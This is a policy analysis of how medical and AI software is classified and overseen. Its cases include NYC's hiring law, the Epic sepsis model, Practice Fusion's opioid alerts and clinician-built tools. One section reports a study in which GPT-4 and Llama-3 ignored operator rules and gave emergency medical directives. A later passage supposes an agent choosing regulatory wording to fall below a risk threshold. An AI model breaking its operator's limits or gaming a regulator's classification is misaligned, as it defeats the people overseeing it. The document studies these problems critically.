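More audits appeared later, though not many. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) found 44 reports covering 116 audits by early November 2024. About 2% of Fortune 500 companies had one, while more than 98% used applicant-tracking software, according to an industry report. The compliance gap is probably smaller than those percentages suggest, because some tracking software may not score applicants and some companies may not have been hiring in New York.

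In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective". The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and identified one problem. The Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential problems in the same set, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). They also made test calls to the city's hotline, and 75% of those about hiring tools never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

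The choice of those 32 companies matters more than the missed problems. Timko and Schmidt, whose consultancy sells advice on such audits, explain that the companies were drawn from lists of employers that had already published an audit. The department's review therefore could not cover an employer that had wrongly exempted itself and published nothing.

The department answered that it had no evidence of widespread non-compliance and too few resources to do more than respond to complaints. It fully accepted ten of the Comptroller's thirteen recommendations, but declined to start looking for violations that nobody had complained about. The lack of evidence is a weak argument because the law produces little of it. Applicants can complain only if they know that software scored them, and they normally learn this from a notice that an employer sends after deciding that the law applies. *Null Compliance*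 describes the department as having no power to investigate proactively, whereas the Comptroller's auditors concluded that it could but rarely did. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) still attributes the law's limited effect to employers' discretion over whether it covers them.

### Why a steep step invites avoidance

These rules share a cliff edge, where a small change in a product's description brings a large change in what its maker owes. US fees for fiscal 2027 illustrate it for two descriptions of the same wristband feature:

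| Description | FDA fees in the first year |
|---|---|
| "See how your blood pressure relates to your sleep" | $0 |
| "Find out whether your blood pressure is too high" | About $42,000 ($13,400 for registration and $28,653 for a 510(k)) |

Testing and the wait add to the burden of the fees. The risk rises too, since the second description will attract more people who have hypertension. But the sensor and its errors are the same under both descriptions, so the danger is unlikely to go from nothing to its full amount when the wording changes, as the fees do.

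A maker saves money with the milder description if

$$C_{\text{above}} - C_{\text{below}} > L + p \times F$$

where the left side is the difference in cost between the two sides of the line, *L* is the income lost by making a more modest claim, *p* is the chance of a penalty and *F* is its size. A maker whose milder description is true faces no penalty, so only *L* holds it back. For a maker whose description is false, enforcement matters as well.

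In New York, a single violation that lasted all year could cost an employer up to $547,500 in fines. If an audit cost $20,000 (an invented figure), an employer that cared only about money would skip it whenever it thought the chance of that fine was below about 3.7%. The city's enforcement record up to mid-2025 gave employers little reason to expect a higher chance. Publishing a bad result could also lead to a discrimination lawsuit, which would give employers another reason not to publish.

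Avoidance also spreads through competition. If one company calls its blood-pressure feature a wellness feature and sells it immediately, a rival that spends a year getting clearance loses customers to that company. Products will then probably cluster just below the line, and a regulator can test for this if it has a record of the products on both sides.

### What regulators have tried

Regulators can judge a product by its function instead of its label. The FDA did this with Whoop and could classify the product well using only the website, the gauge and the company's own account of the feature. The method was less effective at changing what was on sale, since Whoop kept selling the feature for eleven months after the warning, and the policy had changed by the time the case closed. The January policy still includes a test of function, under which a product does not qualify as a wellness product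 if its output prompts a specific clinical action. The FDA also limited its closeout letter to the modified feature, so Whoop cannot rely on it if it brings back the old gauge.

In New York, a test based on function would cover any software that scores applicants, whatever weight the employer says it gives the score. Employers could then no longer avoid oversight by lowering the stated weight from 51% to 50%. The test would also cover employers for whom the score really is a minor factor, which is easier to justify if they only have to provide a short notice than if they need a yearly audit.

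Under the EU's AI Act, AI systems for use in certain fields, including employment, count as high-risk by default. Article 6(3) lets the provider, usually the developer, exempt a system it judges to pose no significant risk, for example because the system performs a narrow procedural task. The exemption does not cover systems that profile people. A provider that uses it must document its reasoning before the system goes on sale or into use, register the system in an EU database and show the assessment to national authorities on request.

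The European Commission proposed deleting the registration duty in November 2025, but Parliament and the Council both reinstated it, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a legal briefing on the negotiations. Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) confirms that the final law kept the duty but requires less information. The amendments also delayed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems by sixteen months, to 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). It is therefore still unknown how well registered self-exemption works.

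The register should at least reduce the uncertainty that Wright and colleagues found. Under a similar duty in New York, any of the 23 employers that used scoring software and considered it exempt would have had to file a record. An employer that used the software and filed nothing would be in breach, even if its reasons for the exemption were good. However, the register would not ensure that the reasons filed are valid, and an authority that reads none of them will catch few bad ones. A company could also avoid the register by denying that its product belongs to a listed field.

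Graduated duties reduce how much a maker can save by staying just below a line. If the $42,000 in the wristband example came in three steps of $14,000, a maker near one of the lines would save only $14,000 by softening its description. A maker prepared to deny any medical purpose would still save $42,000, so graduation helps more with borderline wording than with outright misdescription. It also creates more lines to argue over. In European device law, the pressure on wording is greatest between classes I and IIa, where duties rise steeply. The proposed lighter checks for class IIa would make that rise somewhat smaller.

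Local Law 144 has no lighter requirement for employers below its threshold, so an employer that decides it is exempt has no duties under the law. The city could require every employer that uses software to score applicants to name the product in its job advertisements and state how much weight the score carries, and keep the yearly audit for those that rely on the score most. The statement would take a few minutes to write. Applicants would learn from it that they could complain, and an employer that understated the weight would have made a false statement, which an inspector could check against its hiring records.

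## Where the classification has put software in the wrong place

Software can get too little oversight even when nobody has tried to keep it below a threshold. The best-documented example is a program that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of American hospitals used it without FDA review.

### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems, which sells electronic health records, released its sepsis model in 2018. The model scores each patient every 15 minutes, and the hospital chooses the score at which staff receive an alert. IMDRF's table would place the model high, in category III, because sepsis is a critical situation and an alert that sends a nurse to the bedside drives care.

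The most influential outside test came three years after the release. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, checked the model's scores against the records of 27,697 adults at the University of Michigan's hospitals. These patients had 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019, and developed sepsis in 2,552 of them. With an alert threshold within Epic's recommended range:

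- The model raised an alert in 6,971 stays, or 18% of the total.
- About 840 of those patients had sepsis, so roughly one alerted patient in eight was a real case.
- The model missed the other 1,709 cases, or 67%.
- Only 183 of the patients it caught had not received antibiotics in time.

Staff would therefore have had to assess about 38 patients to find one whose sepsis the doctors were not already treating promptly.

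The researchers also calculated the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing would give 0.5. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan team found 0.63.

In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains the gap between the tool's claimed and measured accuracy. Epic had identified sepsis cases from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently. It had also dated the start of each case to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model could therefore be credited with predicting sepsis that doctors had already noticed. The Michigan team excluded scores from after a clinician had acted, because an alert at that point is of little use.

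Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports Epic's reply that the researchers had picked a low threshold, which would suit a rapid-response team that wants to check many patients. A higher threshold would give doctors and nurses fewer false alarms. Epic also said the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed. This point is fair, because some of those patients might have died. The argument about the threshold is weaker, because a higher one would have missed even more than 67% of the cases, and the AUC does not depend on the threshold.

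*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives a range of 0.47 to 0.83 for the model's AUC at other hospitals, so at the low end it did slightly worse than chance. It performed worst in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses (*Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, University of Michigan), though these hospitals arguably needed it most.

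In 2022, Epic released a second version, which each hospital can tune to its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested it on 227,091 patient encounters in four health systems, all of which had tuned it (*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2026). The AUC was 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version on the same patients. The new version did much better, but its results still depended heavily on the hospital. To catch 60% of cases, one health system had to set the alert at a score of 14 and another at 37. Between 13% and 26% of the patients above those thresholds had sepsis.

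The 60% figure also leaves out some patients. The new version gives no reliable score in the first hour unless the patient has had a blood count, so the researchers excluded anyone who developed sepsis in that hour without one. This removed 30% of the sepsis cases at Michigan. If those cases count as misses, the model caught about 42% of all sepsis cases there (0.60 × 0.70).

By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version, but more than 100 organisations still used the first and had not been forced to switch.

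### The FDA's later treatment of sepsis software

MedTech Dive reported that hospitals were using sepsis tools the FDA had not reviewed, even after the agency's 2022 guidance counted risk scores as device functions. In 2026 the FDA relaxed this position for some long-term risk scores, but not for urgent predictions such as sepsis.

The FDA authorised its first product of this type, Prenosis's Sepsis ImmunoScore, in April 2024 and put it in a new class II category. Doctors use it only after they suspect sepsis and order a blood culture. In April 2026 the FDA cleared Bayesian Health's product, which is closer to Epic's and monitors all adult patients continuously. According to Innolitics, these were the only two products in the category as of June 2026, so Epic's model was still not in it.

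Bayesian Health tested its product on 7,732 encounters in four hospitals, with doctors reviewing every case that might have been sepsis. The company had decided in advance that the lower end of the 95% confidence interval had to exceed 80%, both for catching sepsis and for giving no alert when there was none. The product met the second target, at 89.5%, but missed the first. It caught 185 of 233 sepsis cases (79.4%), with an interval starting at 74.2%. The FDA cleared it anyway, based on the totality of the evidence.

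Only 221 of the product's 1,895 flags (11.7%) were correct. That is about the same share as for Epic's first version at Michigan, although sepsis was rarer in these hospitals (about 3% of encounters), which makes false alarms harder to avoid. FDA review therefore did not solve the problem of false alarms, but it gave hospitals a published figure for missed cases before they bought the product and came with a plan for monitoring performance afterwards. Epic's customers had no such review to consult.

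Anyone who had applied the risk grid to Epic's model would have graded it as high-risk. The failure came earlier, when hospitals began using the model without any requirement that someone outside Epic check it. A high-risk grade would not have revealed the model's low accuracy, but it could have triggered the test that did.

The case also exposes a gap in the American criterion on independent review. A nurse can check an alert by examining the patient, but there was no alert to check in the 1,709 cases the model missed. The same problem arises with messages that the message sorter closes.

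### Alerts that an opioid maker paid for

Practice Fusion sold health-records software to doctors' offices. In January 2020 the US Justice Department announced that the company would pay $145 million to settle criminal and civil investigations. Practice Fusion admitted to soliciting and receiving nearly $1 million in kickbacks from an opioid maker in return for an alert meant to increase prescriptions of the maker's long-acting opioids. The maker was Purdue Pharma, which pleaded guilty later that year to charges that covered these payments.

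The alert prompted doctors to record a patient's pain and then offered treatment options that included opioids. According to the Justice Department, Practice Fusion let drug companies help choose the medical guidelines behind such alerts and the patients who would trigger them, and sometimes the companies drafted the text. The civil settlement also covered thirteen other sponsored arrangements. Some of the alerts did not reflect accepted medical standards.

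IMDRF would give an honest pain alert and a corrupt one the same grade. Both offer clinicians treatment options for the same patients. If the grader treats the situation as serious, both fall in category II for driving care or category I for informing it. Their definition statements would also be the same, perhaps "helps clinicians assess and manage chronic pain". Neither axis reflects who paid for the software or what they wanted from it.

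The alert might have been entirely exempt from oversight under the American test for decision support. It used information from the patient's record, addressed a professional and gave a list of options. Practice Fusion could have met the fourth criterion by citing a guideline. A doctor who looked up the guideline would have found a real document but would not have learned that a drug company had helped to choose it.

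Checking single cases would also have been a poor way to find the bias, because an opioid is a defensible choice for some patients in pain. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an alert appears in a million consultations and changes the prescription to an opioid in one of every 500. That makes 2,000 extra opioid prescriptions, but a doctor who sees the alert 500 times a year would write, on average, only one of them a year. To detect the effect, someone would have to compare prescribing with the alert on and off.

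A simpler safeguard would have the builder declare who paid for a tool and who chose its rules. Practice Fusion might have lied on such a form, but the lie would have been easier to prove than an intention to sell opioids. A pharmacist with no connection to the sponsor could also have compared the alert with current guidelines. In the settlement, the company agreed to retain an independent oversight organisation.

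### Chatbots with no declared medical purpose

Unlike Practice Fusion's alerts, general-purpose chatbots usually have no stated medical use, so they can give the same advice as a regulated device without being classified.

Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2025), in *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output*, tested whether instructions could keep 2024 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Meta's Llama-3 to uses that the FDA does not regulate. Their prompt told each model that it was supporting a doctor's office and had no FDA authorisation. The model could therefore support a professional's judgement but not replace it, which ruled out giving specific directives in an emergency.

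The researchers then made three requests in each of five medical specialties. They asked about preventive care, then about an emergency such as a stroke or an opioid overdose, and finally posed as a desperate intern who did not know what to do. They ran each sequence five times, which gave 25 answers per model to each type of request. They also repeated the experiment with 48 examples from the FDA's own guidance added to the prompt.

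The table gives the share of answers that crossed the line by naming a specific diagnosis or treatment:

| Request | GPT-4, rules only | GPT-4, rules and examples | Llama-3, rules only | Llama-3, rules and examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preventive care | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Emergency | 100% | 100% | 52% | 52% |
| Desperate intern | 80% | 68% | 36% | 76% |

The models followed the rules when little was at stake and broke them in emergencies. Even for preventive care, Llama-3 sometimes began a device-like answer and then replaced it with a refusal. The examples did not change the overall rates in emergencies, and the intern's plea was mostly unnecessary. With 25 answers per cell, the fall from 80% to 68% is only three answers, so the smaller differences mean little.

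Some of the advice that broke the rules could help the patient. Bystanders can give naloxone for an opioid overdose or adrenaline for a severe allergic reaction, as some answers advised, and doing so may save a life. Weissman and colleagues judged all the suggestions clinically appropriate. That is hard to reconcile with their own table of selected answers, where Llama-3's answers include aspirin for a stroke, an allergic reaction and an opioid overdose. Aspirin can make a stroke worse if bleeding caused it, and it does not treat the other two.

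Both models are now old, and the researchers did not try other ways of constraining them, so the experiment is poor evidence of how a 2026 model would behave. It is better evidence that a maker's instructions can fail to control what a model does, and that someone has to test the model to find out. Newer models may also disclaim a medical role less often. EMARKETER reports a study in which 26% of AI answers to medical questions carried a disclaimer in 2022 and 1% did in 2025. The study did not count advice to see a doctor as a disclaimer.

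The FDA has authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component but none that uses generative AI, according to MedTech Dive, and the agency does not oversee commercial chatbots. Some critics think existing law already covers certain products. Martin and Peile (2026), two Harvard students, argue that ChatGPT Health, the health version of OpenAI's chatbot, is an unregulated medical device because its intended use includes diagnosis from symptoms. Ostermann, Freyer and colleagues (2025) make a similar argument about language models that act as therapists in *If a therapy bot walks like a duck*.

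The argument is strongest for a product with "health" in its name, where the FDA could judge the design despite any disclaimers, as it did with Whoop. It is harder to apply to a general chatbot used mostly for e-mails and homework. Weissman and colleagues suggest a new type of authorisation for general decision support, or one that assesses the company instead of each use. They acknowledge that nobody knows how best to show that such a broad product is safe and effective.

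### Reviewed devices that failed anyway

Putting software in the right class helps only if the review that follows can find its faults. Most AI devices in the United States go through the 510(k) route, which often does not require tests on patients. The maker compares its device with an older product, and if the evidence for that product was weak, the new device can inherit the weakness. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* describes how such gaps in evidence pass along chains of similar devices.

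Two studies have examined whether devices with less clinical evidence are more likely to face a recall, in which the maker corrects or withdraws a product:

| | Lee and colleagues | Ren and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Devices | 950 | 903 |
| Recalled | 60 (6.3%) | 43 (4.8%) |
| Timing | 43% of recalls came within a year of clearance | Median of 15 months from authorisation to recall |
| Link to evidence | Odds of recall 2.8 times as high without clinical validation (95% interval 1.6 to 4.7) | 7.8% recalled without a clinical study, 2.6% with one |

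*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) reports 182 recalls, with some devices recalled more than once. Of these recalls, 109 involved errors in diagnosis or measurement. The share of recalls that occurred in the first year was about double that for 510(k) devices in general.

Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, found a threefold difference in the raw recall figures that shrank after they adjusted for other features of the devices. For a typical device with no reported problems, they estimated a 3.7% chance of recall within a year if it had a clinical study and 4.9% if it did not. The uncertainty around both figures is much larger than the gap between them. Devices whose public documents left it unclear whether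 there had been a study had 1.39 times the recall risk of those with one, but the interval, from 0.84 to 3.52, is compatible with no effect.

Hardware may account for some of the raw difference. Ren and colleagues found that 12.1% of products combining software with equipment had a recall, compared with 2.1% of stand-alone software, and Lee and colleagues did not adjust for this. But Ren and colleagues may have adjusted for too much, because they also controlled for safety problems reported after release. If poor testing causes those problems and the problems lead to recalls, the adjustment hides part of the effect of poor testing. The two studies also draw on largely the same FDA list, so neither independently confirms the other. A link between missing clinical evidence and recalls is likely, but its size is uncertain.

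Recalls are also an imperfect measure of failure. Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices that Lee and colleagues studied but accounted for 92% of the recalls. The researchers suggest that investors may push these companies to launch too early. The companies may also sell to more hospitals, so more people could notice a fault. A recall also requires someone to be monitoring the device. Epic's first sepsis model never went through FDA review, so it could not have appeared in either study, however many patients it missed.

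Among the recalled devices that Ren and colleagues examined, the most commonly reported problem was usage, meaning that people did not use the device as the maker expected. A review of the software alone could easily miss this.

### Whether professionals check what they could check

The grid and the American exclusion both give weight to a professional who stands between the output and the patient, on the assumption that people who can check an output will usually do so.

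The most reassuring recent evidence comes from real consultations. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (2026) reports a randomised trial of PreA, a chatbot that helps patients move from primary care to a specialist. If doctors had been copying PreA's assessments, their notes should have differed from those of doctors without it. The researchers could barely tell the two sets of notes apart, and found no significant differences in diagnoses, tests or treatment plans. But this part of the trial did not give doctors wrong assessments to see whether they would object. The notes would also be similar if PreA was usually right and the doctors would have reached the same conclusions anyway.

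Experiments that deliberately include wrong AI advice are less reassuring. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a 2026 review, describes a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals. Correct AI advice made an accurate decision ten times as likely (presumably in odds, since a probability above 10% cannot rise tenfold). Wrong advice made participants significantly less accurate than they were without help. Trainees and non-specialists were more likely to agree with wrong advice, and people deferred more when an output was harder to verify.

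The clearest figures come from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion* (2026) summarises. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
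|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

All of these readers had the image and the training to judge it, so they could have checked every suggestion. Yet even the most experienced were right less than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. Reading a mammogram is not an emergency, so this result suggests that automation bias also affects decisions less urgent than those that most concern the FDA.

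The experiment probably overstates the problem in ordinary practice. The suggestions were simulated, and almost a third of the later ones were wrong, which is a high rate for a product in use. Correct suggestions also account for part of the gap between the columns because they helped the readers, and the comparison is not with radiologists working alone. But a tool that is wrong less often may give its users even less reason to stay alert.

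Older evidence from practice suggests that clinicians check a computer's output more often, but not always. *Black Box Warning* cites a study in which clinicians accepted a computer's wrong diagnosis of an irregular heartbeat in about a quarter of cases. Some patients then received drugs they did not need, including blood thinners. In another study it cites, faulty alerts in electronic prescribing increased the number of prescribing errors. The dose calculator could cause similar errors.

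The earlier risk estimate for the dose calculator assumed that colleagues would catch nine in ten wrong doses. If they caught errors only as often as the radiologists gave a correct rating despite a wrong suggestion, between 55% and 80% would get through. If they did as well as the clinicians reading heart tracings, about 25% would. Checking a dose is a different task from reading a mammogram or a heart tracing, so none of these rates transfers directly, but assuming nine in ten without a test now looks optimistic.

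Explanations are the usual remedy for automation bias, and the American criterion on independent review relies on them. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026) points out that a language model can state why a diagnosis seems likely, which helps a physician verify the reasoning. However, *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice. A fluent justification may make a wrong answer more persuasive.

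An explanation probably helps most when it gives the user something specific to compare with a known fact. The dose calculator could display "factor for women: not applied" beside the patient's sex, and a colleague could spot the contradiction in seconds. A paragraph about how the kidneys clear drugs would not reveal the fault, because it would be true either way. Both would count as explanations, so a reviewer would have to consider what each one lets the user check.

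Professionals can also err by ignoring good advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases, some with a language model and some without. The median score was 76% for physicians with the model and 74% for those without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. Putting a professional in charge of the model's output therefore did not ensure that the better answer was used.

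Training may help people use such advice. According to recent work cited in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026), the benefits of language models may be greater when clinicians also learn about AI. A builder who wants credit for human checking could measure it directly by giving typical users a mix of right and wrong outputs and counting how many wrong ones they reject.

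| Case | Criterion that failed | What would have caught the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Epic's first sepsis model | Qualification: hospitals used high-risk software that nobody had put through device review | A test on each hospital's own records before the alerts went live, including a count of missed cases |
| Practice Fusion's pain alert | Use and seriousness: an honest alert would have received the same grade | A declaration of who paid for the alert and chose its rules, and an independent comparison with guidelines |
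| General-purpose chatbots | Intended purpose: the makers declared no medical use | Tests of the answers to medical requests, repeated for each new model |
| Recalled AI devices | Substantial equivalence: a device could pass without a study on patients | A clinical study before release for some faults, and close monitoring in the first year for others |
| Wrong advice that professionals accept | Independent review: the test is whether users could check, not whether they do | A trial with planted errors and typical users |

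## What changes when an AI agent or its user is the developer

Epic, Practice Fusion and the makers of the recalled devices were companies with staff and customers, so regulators knew whom to contact. Device law assumes a company like that. It also assumes that the company states what its product is for, sells only a few products, changes them little between reviews and has someone other than the builder check the work. *FDA Regulation of Medical AI* (2026), a law-journal article, attributes weak oversight of AI devices to a poor fit with the American legal definition of a medical device, which has hardly changed since 1976. AI-built tools also fit the other assumptions badly, some much worse than others.

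### Who the manufacturer is

EU law defines a manufacturer as a person or organisation that makes a device, or has it designed or made, and markets it under their own name. A clinician who prompts a coding assistant has plainly had something designed. It is less clear whether the clinician "markets" it if they only send colleagues a link.

The company behind the coding model is unlikely to count as the developer, because it sells a general service and does not know the dose calculator exists. The FDA takes a similar view of devices that run on another company's AI model. Covington reports that the device's manufacturer must evaluate the finished device, whatever is known about the model. The agency is considering letting model developers file confidential technical information, but Hall Render notes that such a filing would not clear the model for any medical use.

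The law can usually find somebody responsible, most likely the clinician or the hospital. But a manufacturer has to explain the design, fix faults and keep records for years, which is hard for a builder who, like Blashki, doesn't fully understand the code. Builders also move on. *Physician-Led AI Development in Primary Care* (Nassehi, 2026) draws lessons from a chatbot that a physician built, deployed and then abandoned. An abandoned program is harmless if someone switches it off, but a dose calculator whose author has changed jobs may stay on the ward's shared drive indefinitely, with outdated cut-offs.

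The American Medical Association published a liability framework for clinical AI in October 2026. It splits responsibility among physicians, developers and health systems, and it targets indemnification clauses, which shift legal costs from one party to another (Bruce, 2026, *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*). The dose calculator's developer is also the physician, and the health system may not know the calculator exists. The message sorter's only plausible manufacturer is the clinic that gave an agent access to its inbox.

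### Software made and used inside one institution

Hospitals built their own devices long before coding assistants existed, and European law has a rule for them. Article 5(5) of the Medical Device Regulation excuses a health institution from most of the regulation, including review by a notified body, for devices that it makes and uses itself. The devices must still meet the general safety and performance requirements that apply to them, and the institution must satisfy a list of conditions:

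| Condition | Dose calculator, used on the hospital's own wards | Message sorter |
|---|---|---|
| No transfer to another legal entity, and no manufacture on an industrial scale | Met until the clinician sends the link to another hospital | Probably met |
| Manufacture and use under an appropriate quality management system | Met only if the hospital brings the calculator into its system | Not met |
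| Written justification that no equivalent product on the market meets the patients' needs well enough | Difficult, because kidney-dose calculators are common | Nobody has written one |
| Documents on the design, manufacture, purpose and performance | Perhaps a day's work, with help to explain the code | None beyond the code |
| A public declaration, and answers to the authority on request | Easy | Impossible while the clinic doesn't know about the sorter |
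| Review of experience in use, and correction of faults | Possible, if staff report wrong doses | Difficult, because nobody reads the closed messages |

The Article 5(5) exemption belongs to the institution, so the hospital has to adopt the calculator before it can rely on the exemption. This requirement addresses the lack of a manufacturer fairly well. It does less to catch the missing factor for women, because no one outside the hospital has to check the calculator.

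The condition about equivalent products is now the most outdated. When custom software was expensive, a hospital had little reason to build what it could buy. Now a clinician may be able to build a calculator faster than they can get a purchase order approved, but the condition forbids this even if the result is as good as the commercial product. The ban has a safety rationale, since the commercial product has presumably been reviewed. But a clinician who wants the calculator quickly can get around the ban by not telling the hospital.

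The United States requires less. Under the FDA's 2022 policy on device software functions, a licensed practitioner who creates software solely for their own practice is not a manufacturer, provided they don't promote it for general use by others. Colleagues in the same group practice may use it too. The policy doesn't require a quality system or a public declaration. This is less reasonable when any doctor can create software in an afternoon than it was when few doctors could program.

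Tests that laboratories design for their own use offer another American precedent. The FDA long claimed authority over them but mostly left them alone. Arnold & Porter's *Oversight of Laboratory Developed Tests One Year After ACLA v. FDA* (2026) describes the agency's 2024 attempt to formalise that authority with a rule treating most of them as medical devices. A federal court in Texas struck the rule down in March 2025. The laboratories remain under the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments (CLIA), a federal scheme that certifies the laboratory instead of approving each test. Inspectors look at staff and procedures, and for many kinds of test the laboratory must regularly analyse samples sent by an organiser that already knows their contents.

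Penn LDI's *How AI's Growing Role in Nursing Raises Questions About Safety* reports that the researchers Herman, Weissman and Reece want to oversee medical AI in a similar way. Herman argues that local context matters a great deal for many AI models, and the varied results of Epic's sepsis model across hospitals support this. The scheme would also suit large numbers of tools, because the cost of certifying a hospital does not rise in proportion to the number of tools its staff build. Known samples are harder to transfer. A set of invented patients with agreed doses would work for kidney calculators, but somebody would have to prepare another set for message sorters and for each new kind of tool that clinicians build.

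### Gottlieb's proposal for academic medical centres

Scott Gottlieb, who led the FDA from 2017 to 2019, proposed in 2026 that Congress write a separate framework for AI models that academic medical centres develop and use. RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* summarises his argument that these models should neither face the rules for commercial devices nor go unregulated. Three experts who spoke to RAPS supported the plan. UC Health, the University of California's health system, has six academic health centres and wants something similar. Its *Better care at lower cost through patient-centered artificial intelligence regulatory sandboxes* (2026) asked the US health department for sandboxes, which are supervised settings where innovators can try new products under adjusted rules.

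There is a good case for a middle course, because an academic centre has patient records to test a model on, statisticians to run the test and clinicians who can report when the model goes wrong. A full device submission makes less sense for a model that will never be used outside the centre.

Gottlieb's earlier complaint about the FDA is less convincing. AEI's *New FDA Policies Could Limit the Full Value of AI in Medicine* warns that adding AI to an electronic medical record could turn the entire record system into a medical device. But American law assesses each software function separately, so one regulated function would not make the rest of the system a device.

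The main objection to the 2026 proposal is that hospitals may not carry out the governance it calls for. Stanford HAI, Stanford University's institute for AI, points out that most healthcare organisations don't carry out AI governance, because it takes effort and money and the law doesn't require it. A new statute would make governance a legal requirement but wouldn't provide the staff to do it. Academic centres may not even know which AI programmes they are running. *Implementing AI in Academic Medicine* (Davis, 2026) describes programmes that already affect patients and staff in ways that most institutions do not fully see.

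An institution that builds, judges and uses its own model also has a conflict of interest, though outside inspection could reduce it. Healthcare Dive listed Gottlieb in 2025 as a partner in a venture capital firm and a board member of Tempus AI, a health-technology company. These business interests are a weak reason to distrust the idea, because it isn't obvious how a framework for hospitals' own models would benefit either company.

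The bigger problem for AI-built tools is that oversight may not cover them. The message sorter runs in an ordinary clinic, which has no statisticians. The dose calculator might run in an academic centre, but its finished code contains no AI model, so a law about AI models might not cover it.

### A purpose written to fit the threshold

A clinician who has never thought about a tool's purpose can at least answer questions about it. An agent can write many statements of purpose for the same tool within seconds. Suppose the hospital's form asks for a definition statement, and the clinician tells the agent to get the calculator approved with as little paperwork as possible. The agent could draft several statements, compare them with IMDRF's table and submit the one with the lowest category, even if neither the agent nor the clinician meant to deceive anyone.

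The Bipartisan Policy Center (2026), an American think tank, notes that some companies already choose their wording to stay outside the FDA's jurisdiction. Those companies have to pay people to draft it, but an agent makes the drafting almost free. It is unclear how often agents would choose such wording under an ordinary instruction, but a hospital could easily test this by giving one the form.

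A missing purpose also makes the tool hard to test. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) says that test criteria should come from the design inputs, which are the product's written requirements, and criticizes the FDA's discussion paper for not explaining how to write them for generative AI. With an AI-built tool, the prompt may be the only written requirement. If it asks only for "something that works out doses", a calculator that shows a clearance of 33 instead of 28 still meets it. The calculator would fail a more specific requirement, such as "clearance by the Cockcroft–Gault formula, for men and women", but only if someone had written one.

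When there is no trustworthy statement, a reviewer can judge the tool by its function, as the FDA did with Whoop. This works for the sorter, because a few test messages would show that it closes some of them. But it takes reviewers' time, which the hospital was already short of.

### Tools that change between uses

Device rules let a maker change a product, but they depend on the maker knowing when it has changed. Lenz explains that under US quality rules, a design change triggers new verification after release. An agent that rewrites a program whenever a task requires it would trigger verification several times a day, or never if nobody counts the rewrites as design changes.

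A maker can get the FDA to approve some changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan. Such a plan suits the dose calculator, since it could let the clinician replace a cut-off when a drug's label changes, provided that twenty worked examples still give the right answers. It is a poor fit for the sorter, because the agent may rewrite anything and a plan has to specify the changes it allows. The Bipartisan Policy Center finds that even makers of conventional products have limited room to update a model or widen its use without a new submission.

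Researchers have been building agents that write and keep their own tools since at least 2023. In *Voyager*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023) had a language model play Minecraft by writing a small program for each new task. The system ran the program and returned any errors to the model for another attempt. A separate call to the model judged whether the task was complete. If it was, the system saved the program in a library with a description. When a later task resembled that description, the system retrieved the program so the model could build on it.

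*SkillWeaver* (Zheng, Fatemi and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to websites. An agent explored a site, practised tasks on it and saved the routines that worked as functions. This raised its success rate on a standard set of web tasks by a relative 31.8%. Functions from a stronger agent also raised weaker agents' success rates, by up to 54.3%. A tool can therefore reach users its author never dealt with, and here both author and user are AI agents. The practice is also reaching medicine. *Vibe Medicine* (2026) describes agents that use stored skills to carry out multi-step analyses under the direction of clinicians and researchers.

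A tool's intended purpose can get lost when the tool is reused. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) found in *Your Agent May Misevolve* that agents can unintentionally introduce security weaknesses when they create and reuse tools. The message sorter could easily have started as a routine that an agent wrote to close low-scoring mail in the inbox for supplier invoices, and filed under "sort messages by urgency". Months later, an agent in another session could find that description and run the routine on patients' messages. Without any change to its code, the office administration tool would then probably be a medical device.

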